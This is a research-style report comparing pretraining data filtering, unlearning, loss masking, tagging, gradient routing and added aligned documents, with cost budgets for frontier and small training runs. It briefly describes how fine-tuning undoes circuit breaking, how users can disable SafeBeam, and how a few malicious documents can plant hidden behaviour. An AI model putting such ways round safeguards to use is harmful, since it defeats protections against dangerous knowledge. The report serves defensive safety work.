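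O'Brien and colleagues compared four combinations of filters in an appendix, using either the keyword list alone or the full cascade at each stage. All four filtered both pretraining and midtraining data, so the comparison can't show the effect of filtering only one. But the group released its unfiltered model from before midtraining, and another team could train that checkpoint on filtered midtraining data for about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $2,800. Rathi and Radford's result suggests that the benefit would be small, because the model would already have been trained on 500 billion unfiltered tokens. However, midtraining data is unusually rich in specialised text, so filtering it might matter more than its share of the tokens suggests.

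Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining altogether. Rathi and Radford tested RMU, which fine-tunes a model so that its internal activity on unwanted text moves towards a random pattern, while its activity on other text stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the network that push its activity on unwanted text in an unrelated direction. They think such methods typically don't deeply remove the underlying mechanisms, which would explain why further training can bring the knowledge back.

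In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well before any fine-tuning. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the model saw all the answer options together, and filtering did slightly better when the model judged each answer separately. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. A company adapting an open model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

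Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) also compared filtering with RMU. They trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. The table combines their results with Rathi and Radford's. It shows how much text on the removed subject, relative to RMU, an attacker needed to restore each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

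| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | Biology, 254 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 6.5 to 7 |
| Loss masking | 3 | not tested |
| Token removal | 13 | not tested |
| Gradient routing | not tested | 7 |

Both studies found filtering harder to undo than unlearning, but their estimates of how much harder differ. O'Brien's group reported that filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over its post-training safeguards. The estimates probably differ partly because Wikipedia articles are easier to sort by subject than web pages, so less unwanted text gets past the filter. The result also depends on how well each group tuned its unlearning method. A developer can rely on the finding that filtering is harder to undo, but not on any particular multiple.

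Circuit breaking has one advantage over filtering. It made O'Brien and colleagues' models bad at using dangerous passages in their prompts, whereas filtered models can still use them. Combining the two methods gave the best overall protection, and a developer that has already trained a model on filtered data can add circuit breaking at very little extra cost. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt.

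Removing knowledge may not require control of the original run. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues, who applied unlearning to a model and then trained a new one from scratch to imitate it. The new model never learned the unwanted material directly, so there is less of it to recover. This still requires the compute for another training run, and Lee's group tested it only on models of up to 500 million parameters.

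Putting removed knowledge back is easier. Rathi and Radford, like the *Deep Ignorance* co-author, suggest training a copy of the filtered model on the removed material for approved users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer because most of a filter's effect comes early in training. O'Brien and colleagues propose letting trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of the missing material, which requires no training.

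### Loss masking, tagging and gradient routing

Developers can also leave dangerous text in the corpus and change what the model learns from it. This needs as much control over the pretraining run as filtering does.

Loss masking leaves dangerous passages in the model's input. Rathi and Radford's stricter version, token removal, also replaces each dangerous token with a placeholder, so the token never enters the input. Filtering whole documents would have discarded much more harmless text. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but according to their labels, only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

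Neither version saves training compute, because masked tokens and placeholders pass through the network like any others. If a developer masks 2% of its tokens, roughly 2% of its training compute goes to predictions the model doesn't learn from. For a large model, even this small share is many times the compute used by the scan that found the tokens.

Korbak and colleagues tried an early version of tagging in 2023, using human preferences to guide pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models, with about 100 million parameters, were less toxic than models that had only been fine-tuned.

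Sam and colleagues used the method from *Safety Pretraining*, which inserts a special marker into harmful documents, with a 5% chance at each token. This makes each tagged document about 5% longer, so tagging a tenth of the corpus would add about 0.5% to the training compute. The model learns to predict the marker in harmful text. When the model generates an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam follows several continuations at once and drops any in which the marker becomes likely.

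SafeBeam moves much of the compute from training to everyday use. For every answer, the model follows four continuations, which takes roughly four times as much compute as writing one. For a popular model, the extra compute could soon exceed what the developer saved by tagging text instead of rewriting it. SafeBeam also offers little protection for open-weight models, because users can turn it off.

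*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a method for controlling where in the network a model stores what it learns. A gradient specifies how each parameter should change after a training example. Gradient routing blocks some gradients so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer sets the parameters in that part to zero.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version that reserves a few units in each layer for the unwanted subject. It treats text in three ways:

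- Text that is clearly on the unwanted subject changes only the reserved units.
- Text that is clearly on other subjects passes through the network with the reserved units switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual.

The main benefit is that labelling mistakes do less damage. Once the reserved units have specialised, even unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes those units rather than the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, their method removed more Spanish than filtering did, though the model's English was slightly worse. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as they scaled the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

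In the Wikipedia experiment, gradient routing needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. That would add about $760,000 to the $12.6 million run and $23 million to GPT-4.5's. Having specialists label 200,000 documents would cost an estimated $3.3 million whatever the size of the run. If labels are poor, gradient routing could therefore cost less than improving them for a mid-sized run, but it would cost more for the largest ones. This assumes that the 6% holds for larger models, and Shilov's group measured it only on a very small one.

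### Why good examples can come later

Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, stories added late in pretraining had worked almost as well as stories added from the start. The misalignment rate was 15.2% with the late stories and 13.2% with the others, but with one model of each kind, the difference could easily be chance. The late stage was a billion tokens of continued pretraining. They describe it as the final 1% of base-model training, but it is less than 0.2% of the run.

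Before post-training, stories added late in the run had a larger effect than stories spread throughout it. This was also true of stories about misaligned systems, and the harm from these lasted through post-training when Tice and colleagues added them late, but not when they added them from the start. A developer with limited time to check its data should therefore check the last stage especially carefully.

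O'Brien and colleagues suggest why behaviour might be easier to change late in training than knowledge. Modifying a virus requires precise facts that appear in only a few documents, whereas being honest or refusing a harmful request requires no such facts, and pretraining on most of the web already includes examples of people doing both. New examples only have to change which behaviour the model associates with an AI assistant.

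This would also explain why removing harmful text works well against dangerous knowledge but poorly against toxic or other harmful behaviour. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and those trained partly on rewritten harmful text and refusals were safer.

Added documents can't replace a filter, though. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on false biology documents they had written, the models' scores on dangerous biology often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at spotting clues in the test questions, rather than teaching them true facts.

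### Whether early examples work better

Minder and colleagues are more sceptical of late insertion. They trained one model on reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only in midtraining. The late version resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) at least as well as the early one. But the late version did little better than an ordinary model on questions about the constitution and no better in moral dilemmas.

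The early version's lead also grew with scale on the harder tests. The table shows the lead in percentage points.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

The lead on the full set of constitution questions stayed about the same, as did the small difference in resistance to jailbreaks.

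These results seem to conflict with Tice's. The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Tice and colleagues wrote stories about the situations in many of their test questions. Minder and colleagues' reflections comment on ordinary web pages, and their dilemmas cover values that the training never targeted. Late examples may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations but not to give it values it applies elsewhere. However, Minder's late reflections also did little to improve answers to questions about the constitution they were based on, so there must be another cause. It isn't scale, because Tice's models were larger than both of Minder's.

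Post-training may matter more. Minder and colleagues wrote post-training conversations in the same voice as their reflections and with the same values. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, the early reflections lost most of their advantage in the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues used public conversations unrelated to their stories and found little advantage from early stories, as one would expect from Minder's account.

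The two studies are therefore probably compatible, but nobody has tested this explanation directly. Tice's group released its models, so another team could test it by fine-tuning the early and late versions on conversations that match the stories. At the rate used above, the fine-tuning would cost about $300 per model, not counting the cost of writing the conversations.

Sam and colleagues found that the best time to start also depends on how people use the model. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model read only safe text until they introduced rewritten text, refusals and tags, which they did at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. With SafeBeam, introducing them at the start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tags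 meant. After harmless fine-tuning on maths problems, the models that had them from the start or from 20% were the safest with ordinary generation.

A later start also meant less safety text in total, so these results mix the effects of timing and quantity. They also don't show that an outsider can start late, because every model needed filtered text from its first token.

A developer that controls the whole run can add documents both early and late. Minder and colleagues also trained a model with reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining, and it did well on both values and jailbreaks. Choosing the documents is difficult because each attempt at early insertion takes a full run. Testing candidates late in training takes far less compute, but it could lead a developer to reject documents that would have worked if included from the start.

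### What outsiders can supply

A group with no access to a developer's models can still provide much of what goes into them. Tice and colleagues released about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, their filtered corpora and their test questions. Minder and colleagues released their data, code and models, including intermediate pretraining checkpoints. Sam and colleagues reused the rewritten text from *Safety Pretraining*, which saved roughly $11,000 in generation costs by the earlier estimate. The two projects share several authors, so this reuse is weak evidence that developers will adopt data from strangers.

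Late insertion makes it more practical for outside groups to contribute. If 500 million synthetic tokens are enough, a small group can generate them for a few hundred dollars and spend most of its effort on deciding what they should contain. If a frontier model instead needs stories in 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, that is 150 billion tokens, and few outside groups could check even a reasonable sample of them for quality and variety.

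Trust is a bigger obstacle than price when a developer considers using documents from outside. A small number of malicious documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, so the developer would need to check any it accepted. Having a language model read Tice's 7.5 million aligned documents would cost up to $4,500, at about $0.0006 per document. Generating them again would cost between $2,000 and $6,700. A large developer might therefore prefer to generate its own documents from the published questions and instructions.

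Sharing filters carries a different risk, because someone who wants to use dangerous text can find it with the same classifier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution. A borrowed classifier can also be inaccurate, as Minder's group found when it audited SafeLM. Test sets and audits may be safer to share, since a developer can use them without adding anything to its corpus.

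### What developers say about their own filtering

According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data for safety by August 2025. None gave precise details of what it removed, how much, how it found the text or how it checked the result. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work.

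OpenAI has been more specific than most, at least about the GPT-4o filters it reused for its open-weight model. Anthropic's position is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues cite its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as a public mention of filtering, but this seems to conflict with Jerry Wei's account of why Anthropic rejected filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true if the report referred to other kinds of harmful text, or if the company changed its mind.

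The word "filtering" also covers very different amounts of work. Sam and colleagues note that most pretraining uses simple rules that remove a little harmful content, such as pages from certain web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. These rules need almost no compute and no expert labels. A trained classifier for weapons-related biology needs compute, expert labels and people to maintain it. If developers published the classifier's size, the share of text it read and the share it removed, outsiders could estimate how much compute it used without seeing any of the dangerous text.

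## A worked budget for a frontier-scale run

The budget below is based on an assumed training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs (the published estimate for Grok 4) and an assumed data pool of 30 trillion tokens. The developer scans the whole pool once and trains on about the same amount of text.

### Checking the run and the pool

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost from rental prices of about $2 an hour and again from hardware depreciation plus electricity, and both methods gave the same answer. The hours imply 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu assumed much lower utilisation, so their method gives a higher range of $600 million to $2.8 billion. xAI may have run its chips unusually efficiently or done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate could also be wrong, since Epoch AI relied on vague public statements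 from the company. At 40% utilisation, the run would cost about $700 million.

Thirty trillion tokens is towards the upper end of what open developers report. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a family of Chinese open-weight models, reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes an open web dataset of 24 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026), on a model with extra training in Korean, reports 12.5 trillion, but adds that other developers' tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Reported corpus sizes can therefore differ by a fifth because of the tokenizer alone. The largest closed developers don't publish their corpus sizes. A developer that scanned all 240 trillion tokens of the Common Crawl archive would process eight times as much text as in a 30-trillion-token corpus.

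The assumed compute is high for the assumed amount of text. Using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs on 30 trillion tokens would take a model with 2.8 trillion active parameters, 57 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the DeepSeek models. A real run of this size probably uses more text or spends much of its compute on reinforcement learning. The mismatch affects the compute needed to train on added documents, but not the scanning share, which depends only on the classifier, the pool and the total compute.

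### Scanning 30 trillion tokens

A classifier with 400 million parameters needs 2 × (4 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs to process the pool, about 0.005% of the run's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The table shows the same calculation for larger classifiers, with costs in dollars at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

| Classifier | FLOPs | Share of the run's FLOPs | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of the run's cost |
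|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.005% | 27,000 | $54,000 | 0.01% |
| 8 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% | 540,000 | $1.1 million | 0.2% |
| 70 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% | 4.7 million | $9.4 million | 1.9% |

*Essential-Web v1.0* reports a scan of about this size. It used a classifier with half a billion parameters to label 24 trillion tokens of web pages, which also comes to 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs. The classifier ran 50 times faster than the 32-billion-parameter model that had labelled its training examples. Parameter counts alone would predict 64 times faster, so the formula is a reasonable guide to how compute changes with classifier size.

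It is a worse guide to the absolute cost. O'Brien and colleagues used 2,880 GPU-hours on 550 billion tokens, or about 5,200 GPU-hours per trillion. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens would take 157,000 GPU-hours and cost $310,000. That is nearly six times the figure in the table, but only 0.06% of the run.

Even this figure could be too low, because the keyword list cleared most documents and the classifier processed only about 17% of the tokens. If GPU time rises in proportion to the text processed, scanning everything would take about 920,000 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the run, and cost $1.8 million. That is probably an overestimate, since some of the time was spent on the keyword search.

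The low percentages depend on the size of both the run and the pool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the standard rule. Running the same small classifier over the same amount of text would add 0.27% to that, more than fifty times its share in this budget.

### Writing 500 million or 300 billion tokens

The smaller amount of synthetic text is the amount Tice and colleagues added during midtraining, and the larger is 1% of the pool. Prices for generating the text vary by a factor of about 400.

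*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares measured speeds for several large generation projects. Llama 3.3 70B generated about 1.1 million tokens per H100-hour, and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 generated about 33 million. Scaling the Llama figure by model size suggests roughly 2.5 million tokens per H100-hour for a 32-billion-parameter model, about half the speed that 10% utilisation would give.

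*DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do scientific research, lists token counts and bills for commercial models. These imply prices of $25 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and $5 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Doubleword, a company that runs open models for customers, advertised $0.30 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in early 2026.

| Generator | Per million tokens written | 500 million tokens | 300 billion tokens |
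|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, rented GPUs | $0.06 | $30 | $18,000 |
| Qwen 30B, Doubleword's price | $0.30 | $150 | $90,000 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model, rented GPUs | $0.80 | $400 | $240,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, rented GPUs | $1.76 | $900 | $530,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | $2,500 | $1.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $12,500 | $7.5 million |

The commercial prices leave out prompts and any reasoning before the answer, and including them could triple the bill. But prices are falling. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware.

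It is hard to say whether the cheapest generator would be good enough. When Niklaus and colleagues had models reword web pages for general training, generators above a billion parameters brought little or no improvement. But on the most complicated prompt they tried, a 4-billion-parameter model did better than a 1-billion-parameter one, and writing a story in which an AI system weighs two conflicting duties is probably closer to that case. They also found that one small Qwen model began 7,619 of 10,000 maths problems with the same word. A developer generating 300 billion tokens with a single model would have to watch for this kind of repetition.

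Training on the text costs more than writing it, unless the developer writes it with Opus 5. Adding 300 billion tokens to a 30-trillion-token corpus makes training take 1% longer and cost another $4.9 million, about twenty times the cost of writing those tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model. If reinforcement learning takes up half the run, the extra training costs half as much.

The developer can avoid nearly all of this cost by replacing other text with the synthetic documents, but it then loses whatever the model would have learned from the replaced 1%. Adding only 500 million tokens would cost about $8,000 in training, which is too little to matter.

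### Labels, trial runs and staff

A developer that already has a suitable benchmark could have a language model label most of its examples and pay specialists about $33,000 to check 2,000 difficult ones. For a new topic, the developer might need to spend $200,000 on a benchmark like WMDP and another $170,000 for specialists to label 10,000 documents. If specialists labelled 200,000 documents instead, the total would be about $3.5 million.

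The cost of trial runs varies much more. A pair of models like those of O'Brien and colleagues costs $63,000, but each uses less than a ten-thousandth of the final run's compute. If each model used 1% of the final run's compute, the pair would cost $9.8 million. Each would use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about half as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and would be a serious model by the standards of open developers. If each used 10%, the pair would cost $98 million.

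Staff costs, including overhead and equity, range from $1.8 million a year for two people maintaining an existing filter to $8.9 million a year for ten people covering many topics.

### Low, middle and high cases

In the low case, the developer uses a small, well-engineered classifier, 500 million synthetic tokens, existing tests and one pair of small trial models. In the middle case, its scan is as inefficient as the one by O'Brien and colleagues, and it replaces 1% of the corpus with synthetic text from a 32-billion-parameter model. It also prepares one new topic and trains a pair of models at 1% of full scale. In the high case, it uses a 70-billion-parameter model to read every document and Opus 5 to write the synthetic text, which it adds to the corpus instead of replacing existing text.

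| Cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | $0.05 million | $0.3 million | $9.4 million |
| Synthetic text, including any extra training | under $0.001 million | $0.2 million | $12.4 million |
| Labels and tests | $0.03 million | $0.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Trial runs | $0.06 million | $9.8 million | $98 million |
| Staff for a year | $1.8 million (2 people) | $4.4 million (5 people) | $8.9 million (10 people) |
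| Total | $1.9 million | $15.1 million | $132 million |
| Share of the $490 million run | 0.4% | 3.1% | 27% |
| Share of $11.9 billion in yearly research compute | 0.02% | 0.13% | 1.1% |

Each case is a combination of choices with no probability assigned to it, and few developers would make every expensive choice at once. None of the cases includes lost capability, because nobody has measured it precisely enough to include a figure for it.

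Scanning and writing together come to about $550,000 in the middle case, or 0.1% of the run. Staff cost eight times as much. The trial runs cost almost twice as much as everything else combined, because they scale with the final run while the number of staff does not.

The last row uses Anthropic's 2026 spending, assuming its first-half pace continues. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $1.2 billion of computing on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2025, so the same programme would have taken about five times as large a share of spending a year earlier. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, the middle case would take 0.06% of OpenAI's research computing and the high case about 0.5%.

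### Which assumptions change the total

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the middle case as it was.

| Change to the middle case | Total | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $15.1 million | 3.1% |
| Small classifier at 25% utilisation | $14.9 million | 3.0% |
| 8-billion-parameter classifier at 25% utilisation | $15.9 million | 3.2% |
| 70-billion-parameter classifier at 25% utilisation | $24.2 million | 4.9% |
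| 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 300 billion | $14.9 million | 3.0% |
| Synthetic text added instead of displacing other text | $20.0 million | 4.1% |
| Final run and trials at 40% utilisation | $19.4 million | 2.8% |
| No trial models above 6.9 billion parameters | $5.4 million | 1.1% |
| One new trial model, with an existing one as the baseline | $10.2 million | 2.1% |
| Four trial runs of each version | $44.5 million | 9.1% |
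| One pair of trials at a tenth of full scale | $103 million | 21% |

Classifier size has little effect on cost until the classifier is very large, though it matters more if the scan is also inefficient. The $310,000 scan in the middle case implies a utilisation of about 4%, counting every token as read. At that utilisation, a scan with the 70-billion-parameter classifier would cost $55 million, or 11% of the run. A developer could probably do better than 4% with a model that size, but the potential cost would justify a few months of an engineer's time to make sure.

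The choice between a fixed amount of synthetic text and a fixed share of the corpus could change the cost of writing the text by a factor of 600. It changes the total by less than 2% only because the middle case uses a cheap generator. With Opus 5, the fixed share would cost $7.5 million more than the fixed amount.

In the middle case, trial runs cost more than all the other items once each model in the pair uses more than about half a per cent of the final run's compute. The number of repeats matters as much as the size of each run, and the best published evidence suggests that fewer repeats may be needed than assumed earlier. Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models with different random seeds, at sizes from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters, and found that average scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points between runs. If those figures are standard deviations, the formula for repeats gives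 between one and four runs of each version to detect a one-point drop. The one-point standard deviation assumed earlier gives sixteen runs of each version, which would cost $157 million in total at $4.9 million per run.

But these were averages over twelve benchmarks, and scores in the one or two subjects a filter is likely to damage usually vary more. Each model had also trained on only 21 billion tokens. A developer could measure the variation with many small runs and then train one larger pair, but it would have to assume that the variation doesn't grow with scale.

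Testing the safety data in a model already planned for another experiment would save more compute than reusing a baseline, but a drop in the model's scores could be caused by either the safety data or the change that experiment was testing.

### A developer training a 7-billion-parameter model

A small developer's budget is nearly the opposite. The table compares the middle case with two runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. One uses 550 billion tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The other uses 4.2 trillion, based on the 600 tokens per parameter that Mohri and colleagues take as typical of recent large models. Both runs use the frontier developer's scanning rate, 1% share of synthetic text and label budget, and each assumes a staff of five at $100,000 per person a year. The trial is a pair of models trained on 550 billion tokens.

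| Cost | Frontier run, middle case | 7 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 4.2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | $310,000 | $5,800 | $44,000 |
| Synthetic text | $240,000 | $4,400 | $34,000 |
| Labels and tests | $370,000 | $370,000 | $370,000 |
| Trial runs | $9.8 million | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| Staff | $4.4 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $15.1 million | $940,000 | $1.0 million |
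| Final run | $490 million | $31,000 | $250,000 |
| Total relative to the run | 3.1% | 30 times | 4 times |

Training on almost eight times as much text adds only about 7% to the small developer's bill. Labels and staff make up more than four-fifths of the bill in both columns. If the developer paid frontier salaries with equity, staff alone would cost 140 times as much as the shorter run.

Scanning and synthetic text also come to about a third of the cost of either run here, compared with 0.1% at the frontier.

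A small developer could not sensibly spend 30 times the price of its run on these measures. It could instead borrow an existing classifier, pay a specialist $17,000 to audit 1,000 of the documents the classifier flags, and give one person six months to do the rest. Adding the scan and one unfiltered model for comparison brings the total to about $104,000 for the shorter run, more than three times the cost of the run itself. The audit would measure false alarms but not misses, and the developer could filter only topics for which a classifier already exists.

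Adding good examples costs less than filtering. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their synthetic documents by adding them during midtraining, which costs about $3,600 in compute for a model of this size. Generating 500 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would cost $400. The developer would spend about $54,000, more than nine-tenths of it on salary, if the same person worked for six months and did one extra midtraining run as a comparison.
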